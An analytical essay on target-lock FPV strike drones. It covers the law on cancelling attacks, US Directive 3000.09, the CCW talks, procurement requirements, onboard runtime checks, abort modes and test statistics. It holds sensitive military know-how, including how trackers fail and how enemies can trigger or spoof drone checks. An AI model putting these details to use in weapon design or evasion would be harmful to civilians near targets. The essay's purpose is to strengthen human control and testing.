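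The 2023 version has no such clause. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if the weapon has no mode intended to work autonomously, so a drone that starts seeking its own targets when its link drops would need approval. This probably changes little in practice, because the 2012 version also required senior approval for weapons designed to choose their own targets for an attack. But the directive no longer contains a plain instruction about jamming that an engineer could turn into a test, and the 2012 clause can no longer be cited as current American policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive an inadequate response to the risks and concluded that it revised the old one without radically changing it.

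A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update to the policy within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the latest update. That version appears to have still been in force in November 2026, after the deadline.

The memorandum could lead to stronger or weaker rules on takeover. CSIS reports that it requires controllability in AI systems, defined as the ability to monitor outcomes and take corrective action. For a strike drone, corrective action could mean an abort during the descent, or only a software update after a bad result. But the memorandum also aims to speed up military use of AI. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a separate Pentagon policy requiring vendors to accept "any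 lawful use" of their models, and says the policy implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints.

Outside proposals for the update focus on other problems. A CSIS proposal would expand the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that assigns targets to many drones at once, and a Just Security proposal would set a clearer limit on target groups. These changes would affect who or what chooses the target, but they would not settle what the drone should do if the operator has chosen properly and then loses the link.

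### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, comes closer to a duty to intervene. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the treaty. CSIS writes that Russia develops its V2U drone without the West's ethical or regulatory limits, but Article 57 binds Russia even if its forces disobey it. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it.

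Some of the duties apply before an attack. Those who plan or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. They must not launch the attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Paragraph 2(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that civilian harm would be excessive. If a supposed military truck turns out to be an ambulance, the attack has to stop. If a child walks up to a military truck, the attack isn't automatically unlawful, but the attacker must weigh the expected harm against the truck's military value. An empty supply truck would have much less military value than a loaded rocket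 launcher.

The article doesn't state what happens if the weapon can't be recalled. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty in paragraph 2(b) extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. The rule in the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined, similarly requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. On this view, a pilot whose link has failed breaks no rule by failing to turn the drone around.

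That is probably the better reading, because the alternative would outlaw much of ordinary warfare. An artillery shell fired at a target 20 km away is in the air for about a minute, and nobody can call it back. Asaro's stricter standard, which requires that the operator be able to react to any change, would rule out most locked attacks on a jammed target. It is a proposal for what the law should require, and it goes further than the treaty's text.

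But an attacker can't avoid the article by choosing a weapon that makes cancellation impossible, because the article also imposes a duty on the choice of weapon. Suppose a crew has a cabled drone and a locked radio drone, either of which could destroy a truck parked in a village street. If the cabled drone would let the pilot turn away from a passer-by, the commander needs a reason to use the radio drone. The United Kingdom's declaration defines "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, including military as well as humanitarian considerations. A high risk of the cable snagging on overhead wires would be a good reason. Saving a few hundred dollars might be a weaker one, although an army short of drones would argue that cost limits how many attacks it can make.

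The duty to cancel an attack also still applies after lock, for as long as somebody can act on it. If the link works but the drone's designer left out an abort command, the designer, rather than jamming, has made cancelling impossible. A buyer who accepts that design should expect closer scrutiny than one whose drone has an abort command that fails under jamming.

Besides the pilot, a drone crew can include someone who watches the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to engage. According to CSIS, three to six people are involved in one FPV strike. If a second drone shows civilians arriving at a targeted truck, the commander may be unable to stop the drone already diving at it but can still hold back the next one.

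Paragraph 2(b) depends on what "becomes apparent", and a pilot who has lost the video won't learn that a family has reached the truck. It therefore offers the least protection in heavily jammed areas, which makes the earlier duty to verify the target more important. If the pilot expects the picture to sharpen during the descent, locking on to a blurred vehicle 500 m away may be defensible as a provisional step. If the pilot expects to lose the picture at 300 m, the blurred view may be the last one anybody gets, and it is harder to justify not checking with another drone first.

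### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons that are indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its expert group finished a set of "elements for an instrument" in time for the treaty's Review Conference in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted governments to base a new protocol on these elements, and wanted that protocol to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

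António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had sought a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but the conference agreed to less. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. The instrument could still become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open.

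Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those that objected. The convention works by consensus, so any of the three could block a stronger mandate. The month before, 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, which can vote.

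The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, together with Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The ICRC also wanted binding rules within a year and said afterwards that the conference had missed an opportunity. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

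Even the rules these groups want might not cover target lock. Human Rights Watch describes autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". A drone that follows a truck or soldier its pilot marked has had human input on the target, so it would probably fall outside this definition. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover a drone that selects soldiers by itself, but it is unclear whether it would cover one that loses its link after its pilot has selected the soldier. The ICRC's call for timely intervention and deactivation would help people near the target, but it is also part of a proposal about autonomous weapons, so it might not apply to target lock either.

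The expert group's earlier texts allow human control at different times. Principles that the convention's members adopted in 2019 let human–machine interaction take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, which can include design and planning. Drafts that the group discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under that wording, one government could argue that marking a tank in an empty field is enough, and another could argue that an attack in a town requires a working abort command. To settle the matter for weapons like these, the group will have to say whether human control must continue after the target is chosen.

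US Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. Just Security notes that the standard doesn't require an operator to be in constant control. The War on the Rocks essay similarly places human judgement in the decision to authorise force before a weapon is deployed. Both views accept a weapon that nobody can stop after launch, provided that someone accountable made a sound decision to use it.

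### What Ukraine promises

Ukraine's official position is that a human decides every strike. A pilot meets this standard by marking the target, even if nobody can stop the attack afterwards.

The position is also hard to test. In 2025, CSIS found that Ukraine had no definition of autonomy or autonomous weapons in law or policy, and that Ukrainian sources often used "autonomous" for any unmanned system or for one with basic automatic functions. It is unclear whether Ukraine has since adopted a definition. Without one, "decides" can mean that a pilot marks one truck, or that a commander approves a type of target on a particular road or sends a drone to attack whatever it finds in an area. Fedorov's account of strikes in Crimea by a drone that chooses its own targets fits the official position only if "decides" has one of the looser meanings.

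The current ability to override autonomous functions may also be temporary. CSIS describes a long-term Ukrainian objective, not yet a written strategy, to use autonomy wherever it improves results and limit human input to engagement decisions. A drone built to that plan would need an abort command and a working link only if an engagement decision includes the choice to continue an attack as well as the choice to start one. Ukraine could remove much of this ambiguity by defining when an engagement decision ends, without waiting for international talks in Geneva to settle the question.

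### The comparison with fire-and-forget missiles

Armies have long used missiles that nobody can steer after launch, which gives supporters of target lock a good precedent. The gunner of a Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, locks its seeker onto a vehicle, fires and takes cover. Directive 3000.09 places such "fire and forget" missiles in the same category as drones with terminal guidance. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, goes further and searches for enemy radars to attack without human help.

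An FPV drone with target lock can look restrained compared with artillery. Its pilot has usually watched the target on live video, and the time from lock to impact is under 20 seconds at common speeds. An artillery crew may never see its target, and no one can control the shell for a longer period. If the absence of human takeover made a weapon unacceptable, that objection would apply to most artillery even more strongly than to target lock. Anyone who objects to the drones therefore has to explain how they differ from artillery.

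The reason for giving up control differs between self-guiding missiles and FPV drones. The gunner of an older wire-guided missile had to stay in view of the enemy and steer until impact, so a missile that guided itself could save the gunner's life. An FPV pilot several kilometres away is about as exposed whether the software or the pilot flies the last 300 m, so the benefit of the software is a better chance of a hit. That is a legitimate military purpose, but a weaker reason to give up control than protecting a soldier's life.

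The number of weapons with target lock also matters. A Javelin costs well over $100,000, so crews mostly save it for targets worth that much, while target lock is cheap enough to put on drones that Ukraine and Russia build by the million. Assuming, for illustration, that 2% of locks ended on the wrong object, 5,000 missiles would produce 100 such errors and a million drones would produce 20,000. Because the drones are cheap, crews can also use them on targets not worth a missile, such as a single motorcycle.

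An error rate that caused little concern for a scarce missile could do serious harm across millions of drones, so an army that expands its use of target lock has a stronger duty to find out what that rate is. This doesn't show that any single locked attack is wrong. As defenders of target lock can fairly point out, the law judges each attack separately, and a locked drone that replaces several artillery shells may leave civilians safer overall.

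The weaker sensors on cheap drones affect the precedent more directly, because the directive accepts fire-and-forget missiles only if crews use tactics that maximise the probability that only selected targets are inside the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area it searches for a target. A tracker that searches an area ten times as wide as a 7 m truck covers a width of about 70 m. That area may contain only one vehicle in open country, but on a busy road it may contain several that a cheap camera may not tell apart. A drone crew can meet the condition by waiting for the truck to leave the traffic.

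The precedent of fire-and-forget missiles is weakest when the target is a person. Those missiles were mostly built to hit tanks, ships, aircraft and radars, which don't often stop being lawful targets in the seconds before impact. But the law protects a soldier from attack if he clearly surrenders or is too badly wounded to defend himself, and he can raise his hands in less time than the drone needs to cross a jammed area.

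Bullets and shells can't be recalled either, so a soldier who surrenders while one is in the air has never had much protection. But a bullet gives him no time to surrender, and a shell doesn't follow him if he runs. A drone locked onto him can follow him for ten seconds or more while he tries to surrender, and there may be nobody on the other side who can see him doing it.

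## Writing requirements for weapons that cannot be taken over

A buyer who wants a person to stay in control of an attack drone might write, "The operator shall be able to abort until impact," but a drone can meet that requirement without giving anyone useful control.

On a test range with no jamming, the drone turns away when the pilot presses a button, so it passes the test. Two hundred metres from a truck with a jammer, the same drone might never receive the command. The manufacturer could instead make the drone break off whenever it loses contact with its operator. An operator would then have been able to stop any attack that reached its target, but the drone would be useless against jammed targets. A cabled drone comes closest to actually meeting the requirement, so a buyer who means it literally should probably order one. Even then, the pilot could not stop the attack right up "until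 impact", because a pilot with average reactions needs over five seconds to notice a problem and turn the drone away.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often inconsistent or untestable. In its example, engineers who don't know autonomy well may require a robot arm to pick up a tool but also forbid it to touch objects. If they instead list the objects to avoid, the list will omit any they didn't think of. A drone buyer creates a similar contradiction by requiring that an operator be able to abort the attack until impact and that the drone continue its attack under jamming. The drone can't meet both requirements once the link is lost, so the manufacturer has to choose which one to ignore.

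### What an American tender asks for

The United States is buying small attack drones through a series of contests, the $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program. The rules for the second contest, set out in S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), require every drone to withstand radio jamming and the loss of communications and satellite navigation, but do not require that an operator be able to abort after target lock. To enter, a drone has to fly safely, carry a training charge that shows whether it is armed, have a wireless command link and meet supply-chain rules.

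The rules also list features that could help a drone win, including "robust pixel locking" and software that continues the mission "after the command link is severed". Neither is mandatory, and other American rules, such as Directive 3000.09, still apply. But the tender gives a manufacturer with limited time much more reason to work on finishing attacks than on stopping them.

The programme buys the drones that perform best in its contests, so the scoring matters more than it would in an ordinary purchase. S2MARTS says strike accuracy, speed and the mental load on the operator will count heavily, but the government won't share its scoring method. If judges reward only hits, a drone that correctly breaks off scores no better than one that misses. The buyer could include scenarios in which the drone should not strike, for example because a civilian car pulls up beside the target after lock.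 These would fit easily into the final contest, where soldiers fly the drones in scenarios that manufacturers don't fully know in advance.

### Separate requirements for a live link and a dead one

A workable version of the abort requirement has to say what happens in each state of the link. The figures here are invented to show the form:

- Link endurance. With the operator 12 km away and a jammer of stated power on the target, video and commands shall both last until the drone is 300 m from the target, in at least 90 of 100 approaches.
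- Link present. A single abort command, sent at least three seconds before impact, shall make the drone break off without further input, in at least 95 of 100 approaches.
- Link lost before lock. The drone shall not attack.
- Link lost after lock. The drone may attack only the object that the operator confirmed, and only within set limits on area and time. If it can't stay within them, it shall break off in the way the crew chose before launch.

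The endurance requirement prevents a manufacturer from passing the abort test by classifying every difficult approach as one in which the link had already failed. The 12 km distance matters because a drone seems much more resistant to jamming when its operator is close.

"Link lost" also needs a definition, because the command and video links can fail separately. The drone can detect when commands stop arriving, but not when the pilot loses video, because video travels only from the drone to the pilot. The control station would have to report the loss over the command link, if that link still works. The simplest rule is to apply the link-lost limits as soon as either link fails, but have the drone still accept any abort command that gets through, for instance from a crew watching through a second drone.

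The pilot also has to know which rules apply. Directive 3000.09, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, requires an interface "readily understandable to trained operators". For target lock, that could mean an on-screen warning, before the pilot commits, that the drone will continue if the link fails.

### What the crew has to settle before lock

Lock may be the last point of human control, so anything that only a person can judge must come before it.

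The first such judgement is which object to attack. The pilot should confirm the software's selection with another action. This takes perhaps a second and resolves cases such as when the mark lands between two cars.

A limit on distance is harder to set, because the drone must be close enough for the pilot to recognise the target but far enough from the jammer to keep its video link. Suppose a pilot needs a truck to be 20 pixels wide to recognise it reliably (another invented figure). With the cheap camera assumed earlier, a 7 m truck reaches that width at about 145 m, well within typical jamming range. To recognise the truck before locking on at 400 m, the pilot would need a camera with nearly three times as much detail or a closer view from a second drone. A buyer who specifies only the lock distance may get a drone that locks onto things its pilot can't identify.

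Limiting the time to impact reduces the area the crew has to check for civilians. In 18 seconds, a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 27 m, and a car at 40 km/h covers 200 m. The crew so has to look for people up to 27 m beyond the charge's dangerous radius, and for cars within about 200 m on any road leading to the target. Cutting the time to 10 seconds reduces those distances to 15 m and about 110 m.

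No drone in this war has shown that it can judge whether civilians are at risk, so the requirement has to assign that task to the crew. It could require that someone has viewed the area within the last 30 seconds and that the system records who did. This would add almost no work in an empty field, but it may rule out many attacks in a village. A commander who still wants to make those attacks could use a cabled drone.

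### What the drone can check by itself

After the link fails, the drone can still compare what is happening with what the pilot approved. Four checks seem realistic on a small computer:

| Check | Error it could catch | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The tracker still holds the object | A sudden jump, or a target that stays hidden too long | A slow drift onto the background |
| The type is unchanged | A lock that moves from a truck to a pile of rubble | A lock that moves from one truck to another |
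| The object is inside the permitted area | A chase that leads into a village | A switch to a vehicle parked alongside |
| The time limit has not passed | A long pursuit after the crew's information has gone stale | Any error within the limit |

The time check needs only a clock, but the area check needs a position estimate, which is difficult to get without satellite navigation. The permitted area therefore has to be larger than the likely error. A 20 m limit is of little use if the estimate may be off by 30 m. The type check works only on drones that classify objects, not on those that follow a patch of pixels. None of the four checks would detect a civilian approaching the intended target.

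The checks should run separately from the tracking and steering software, because a tracker that has settled on the wrong vehicle may report high confidence. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes such an arrangement, called runtime assurance, in which a simpler program with predictable behaviour monitors the autonomous software and can intervene to put the system into a fail-safe condition. According to the guidebook, a validated monitor reduces the amount of evidence needed about the software it monitors, but it takes computing power and needs its own testing. The guidebook also calls defining the boundary of safe behaviour a significant challenge. For a drone in a dive, it is hard even to define a fail-safe condition.

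### What the drone does when a check fails

Every way of breaking off leaves a hazard.

A drone that cuts its motors keeps moving as it falls. If it were flying level at 100 km/h and 50 m above the ground, it would travel almost 90 m further before it landed, ignoring air resistance. In a steep dive close to the target, it would probably come down near the point it was already heading for. The charge may still explode, or it may lie there until someone picks it up.

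Climbing away keeps the charge off the ground for the moment and gives the link a chance to return. A drone flying at 100 km/h needs about 11 seconds to get from the center of a jammed area with a 300 m radius to its edge. The pilot may then be able to attack again or bring the drone down somewhere empty. If contact doesn't return, the drone keeps flying with a live charge, a draining battery and nobody in control. A drone that is already very low may also lack the room to climb.

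Disarming the charge reduces the risk of an explosion. American drones in the programme must have a safe-and-arm device, which S2MARTS defines as a part that prevents accidental initiation and sets off the warhead only under defined conditions. The application also calls for a short video of the training charge being armed and made safe. But a disarmed drone still hits the ground at speed, and its explosive, which must weigh at least 2 kg on the tender's long-range models, remains for a child to find or an enemy to reuse. Destroying the drone in the air avoids leaving the explosive behind but scatters fragments over whoever is below.

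The guidebook recommends a form of hazard analysis that suits this problem. For each command, analysts ask what happens if the system fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too briefly. If the command is to break off an attack, a drone that never does so may hit the wrong car, and one that does so without cause wastes a strike. A drone that breaks off too late may fall among bystanders, and one that stops climbing too soon comes back down in the same place.

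The guidebook also reports that experts applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the aircraft had gone through its mandatory safety processes. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. One finding was that the manoeuvre meant to ensure a safe handover from software to human might itself be unsafe. A drone that climbs out of a jammed area and returns control to a pilot who isn't expecting it needs the same scrutiny.

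No single response is right everywhere, so the requirement should be that the crew chooses one before launch. Disarming and dropping may be fine over an empty minefield. For a flight near a village, the crew might set the drone to climb, wait 20 seconds for the link to return and then fly toward open ground. The choice should be part of the mission plan, because crews are likely to leave a setting buried in the software at the manufacturer's default.

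### How many good strikes to give up

Onboard checks also stop some attacks on the right target. An example with invented numbers shows the size of the trade.

Suppose crews make 1,000 locks, 50 wrong and 950 good, and every lock the drone doesn't stop ends in a strike. If the drone's check stops 80 per cent of the wrong locks and 10 per cent of the good ones, wrong strikes fall from 50 to 10. The army also loses 95 good strikes, or about 2.4 for each wrong strike prevented.

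The army could make up the loss by launching more drones. To get back to 950 good strikes, it would need about 1,111 locks, which would also produce about 11 wrong strikes. At $600 a drone, the extra 111 would cost about $67,000, or roughly $1,700 for each wrong strike avoided. But about 150 drones would break off and come down somewhere else. If one in four of those hurt someone, those injuries would nearly cancel the benefit of the check, so the buyer has to specify both the check and what the drone does when it breaks off.

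Designers can make a check stricter or more lenient, and each step towards strictness usually costs more than the one before. These figures, also invented, are for the same 1,000 locks:

| Check | Wrong strikes left | Good strikes lost | Good strikes lost per extra wrong strike prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | – |
| Lenient: stops 50% of wrong locks, 2% of good | 25 | 19 | 0.8 |
| Medium: stops 80% of wrong locks, 10% of good | 10 | 95 | 5 |
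| Strict: stops 95% of wrong locks, 30% of good | 2.5 | 285 | 25 |

The lenient check would be hard to argue against. Whether the strict check is worth having depends on who is near the targets and what the lost strikes would have achieved, since a rocket launcher that survives may go on to kill people.

This trade-off also depends on how common wrong locks are. If 5 locks in 1,000 were wrong, the medium check would stop 4 wrong strikes and about 100 good ones, or 25 good strikes lost for each wrong one prevented. If 200 in 1,000 were wrong, it would stop 160 wrong strikes and 80 good ones. No rate of wrong locks has been published for these drones, so a buyer who sets the check today has to guess it.

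If nobody else decides how strict the check should be, a programmer will decide by choosing a number in the code. The guidebook says that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester, and it recommends documenting the accepted risk before deployment. But a programmer has no authority to weigh civilians' lives against soldiers'. The military buyer should set a minimum in the contract, with legal advice, and commanders should be able to make the check stricter for a particular area. Pilots should not be able to loosen it in flight, because a pilot who has just lost three drones to false alarms has an obvious reason to switch it off.

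### Testing with the jammer on

To test the link-lost requirement, testers should start jamming at moments the pilot can't predict, and should cut the video, the commands, and both together in separate runs. The guidebook's term for this is failure path testing, in which testers follow the sequence of events that leads to an error and examine how the system handles it.

Testing drones against jamming is hard to arrange in the United States. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, citing a briefing by Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who represents the Drone Dominance Program on testing, reports that both government and commercial ranges face tight limits on jamming and on frequency-hopping radios. Each test also needs permission from the civil aviation and communications regulators, which is slow to get. The programme is working on faster approval but gave no date. Testers who can't get permission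 could instead switch the radios off at random moments. That would show what the drone does on its own, but not how close it gets to a real jammer before losing contact.

Test results should count strikes on the wrong object separately from ordinary misses. Suppose two drones each hit the right target in 80 of 100 attacks. In the other 20, the first hits only empty ground, while the second hits empty ground 12 times and other vehicles 8 times. Their hit rates are the same, but a commander would want to use only the first near a village. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational tests of military AI, tells testers to measure both how often a system performs its assigned tasks correctly and how often it performs unintended ones.

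The report should also include any strike that hits the right truck while a family is beside it. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it, counted both unacceptable collateral damage and damage to things operators never meant to attack as unintended engagements. Testers can put dummies near the target, or move them into the area on rails after the drone locks on, and record whether the crew or the drone reacts.

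Wrong locks happen too rarely by chance to test the onboard checks efficiently. If 5 per cent of locks are wrong, a tester needs 1,000 locks to see 50 wrong ones, and a check measured as catching 80 per cent of those could still be off by about 11 percentage points either way. Testers can provoke wrong locks more quickly with similar trucks, shadows and smoke. Those runs show how well a check works against the errors testers thought of, but not how often errors occur in normal use. A buyer needs both kinds of trial and should keep their results separate.

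### How many trials are enough

Suppose the buyer wants a wrong-object rate below 1 per cent. A drone that is wrong exactly 1 per cent of the time has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of completing *n* independent trials without an error. For 95 per cent confidence, that probability must fall below 0.05, which takes 299 trials, so about 300 flights without a wrong strike would support the claim. If one error occurs, the total needed rises to 473.

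Smaller trials say much less, even when nothing goes wrong:

| Trials without a wrong strike | Highest wrong-strike rate that the result can't rule out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Real contests are near the top of this table. At the first American contest, teams flew about 800 sorties in two weeks, according to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*. The 25 companies averaged 32 sorties each, divided among four kinds of mission. The qualifying round of the second contest uses up at least 20 drones of each type. Companies that reach the contest's later stage deliver 120 drones, but soldiers use some of those for training. These numbers may be enough to rank drones by hit rate, but not to show that wrong strikes are rare.

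A buyer who demands 299 perfect flights will also reject good drones. A drone with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would fail that test about 78 per cent of the time. Planning for 473 flights with one error allowed, or a longer test with two, is fairer to manufacturers but costs more.

The arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble real attacks and don't all repeat the same conditions. Three hundred dives at one white truck on a sunny afternoon are closer to a single trial than to three hundred separate ones. Results from open fields don't carry over to towns, and summer results may not carry over to snow, so each setting needs its own flights. Simulation can cover some of the conditions that flights miss. The guidebook recommends alternating between methods that cover many situations cheaply, such as simulation, and a smaller number of realistic tests that check the simulation.

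### When the software changes

The results of a 300-flight trial apply only to the software version tested. According to CSIS, Ukrainian developers train small AI models on small datasets so that they can update them quickly. Burkardt said that battlefield feedback changes requirements roughly every 45 days. A manufacturer that released a new version every 45 days and repeated the trial each time would need about 2,400 test flights a year.

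The guidebook suggests keeping safety-critical code separate from the rest, so that a change to one part doesn't require a full test of the other. If an update leaves the abort command and the onboard checks untouched in their own block of code, their earlier test results are still useful, provided the surrounding software still passes them the same information. But the tracker determines how often the drone picks the wrong object, and developers probably change it most often, so separation protects the evidence about aborts better than the evidence about wrong locks.

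For the tracker, the manufacturer can replay video from earlier trials through the new version and look for locks that used to hold and now drift. Replays reduce the number of live flights needed but can't replace them all, because the recorded drone can't respond to the new software's steering. Developers may also tune the software to footage they have already seen. The manual therefore requires an independent set of test data that includes unfamiliar examples and that testers never share with developers.

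Hardware changes also matter, because a guidance module that passed its tests on one drone may perform worse with another's camera or flight controls. CSIS reports that Ukraine is registering guidance modules as separate components that meet NATO standards, so that the armed forces can buy them more easily. Testing one module instead of every drone that carries it would save a lot of work, but could miss these differences. Under the manual, testers should consider what happens when an AI model moves between platforms, including the effect of shrinking it to fit.

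Under the manual, testing also continues while troops are using the weapon. If crews recorded every lock, the records from a few thousand attacks would reveal more about wrong locks than any range trial, as long as someone read them and crews weren't penalized for reporting errors.

### Cost on a cheap drone

Manufacturers can fairly object that all this belongs on a missile, not on a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. Prices are also supposed to fall, and the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025) set out a plan to cut the price of each drone from $5,000 to $2,300 over four contests.

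The cost of testing per drone depends on the size of the order. Using up 299 drones at $480 each costs about $144,000, or $1.44 per drone on an order of 100,000. At the $4,500 that the American tender pays for a long-range drone, the same trial costs about $1.35 million, or $168 per drone on an order of 8,000. Many flights needn't destroy the drone, since a test can end with a late abort. Large manufacturers can spread the cost over many drones, but it is a burden for a workshop that sells a few hundred. Such a workshop could buy a module that someone else has tested and run a smaller trial of that module in its own drone.

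Time and area limits are mostly software, so they add little to the price of each drone. A better camera adds more, and so do false alarms, because in the worked example the army needs 11 per cent more drones to achieve the same number of good strikes. At $600 a drone, that adds about $67 for each of the original 1,000. These costs are significant for an army that is short of drones, but they are smaller than many of the price differences between drones.

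### Wartime pace

An army at war can't wait years for perfect evidence. Burkardt said of the American programme, "We were happy to get the 60 percent solution." The June 2026 presidential memorandum on Directive 3000.09 is meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that shortens testing.

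Trials can go faster than the objection implies. At the rate of the first American contest, about 57 sorties a day, one design could fly 299 trials in just over five days. However, 78 types of drone qualified for the second contest, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*, and testing them all this thoroughly would take more than a year at that rate. Testing only the ten or so winners would take about 52 days, still longer than the 45-day cycle.

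A buyer can instead approve more uses as the evidence grows. The guidebook describes certifying autonomous systems task by task, as armed forces do with people, and withholding approval for tasks the system hasn't yet been shown to do reliably. Fifty-nine flights without a wrong strike would show an error rate below 5 per cent. That might justify using the drone against vehicles in an area that civilians have left, while use in towns and on busy roads would require 300 flights or more. Troops would get the weapon within days, and it wouldn't be tried out around the people most at risk from its errors.

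### Checks that an enemy can trigger

If a drone breaks off whenever its target disappears for a second, the other side will soon learn to use smoke. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary umbrella set off one of their checks in two-thirds of cases. If Russian crews could make a check stop 50 per cent of good attacks instead of 10 per cent, the army in the worked example would lose 475 good strikes instead of 95, and its commanders would probably switch the check off.

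The requirement should therefore avoid triggers that the enemy controls completely. The most obvious is loss of the link, so the rewritten requirement lets a drone continue without it if the other conditions still hold. A clock is hard to tamper with from outside. An area limit is harder to trigger with smoke or paint than a check on appearance, although false satellite signals could mislead a drone that relies on satellite navigation.

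Enemies will always be able to trick appearance checks, and the tracker itself. Smoke that sets off a false alarm might have shifted the lock to another vehicle if there had been no check, so some of the strikes that the army blames the check for losing would have missed anyway. Testers can measure how many strikes the check really loses by running the same tricks with it on and off. The buyer should keep the exact thresholds secret and repeat the tests whenever the enemy changes its methods. If a trick makes the check stop most good attacks, a commander may reasonably relax the check in empty country. Near a town, it is better to use a cabled drone or wait for the smoke to clear.
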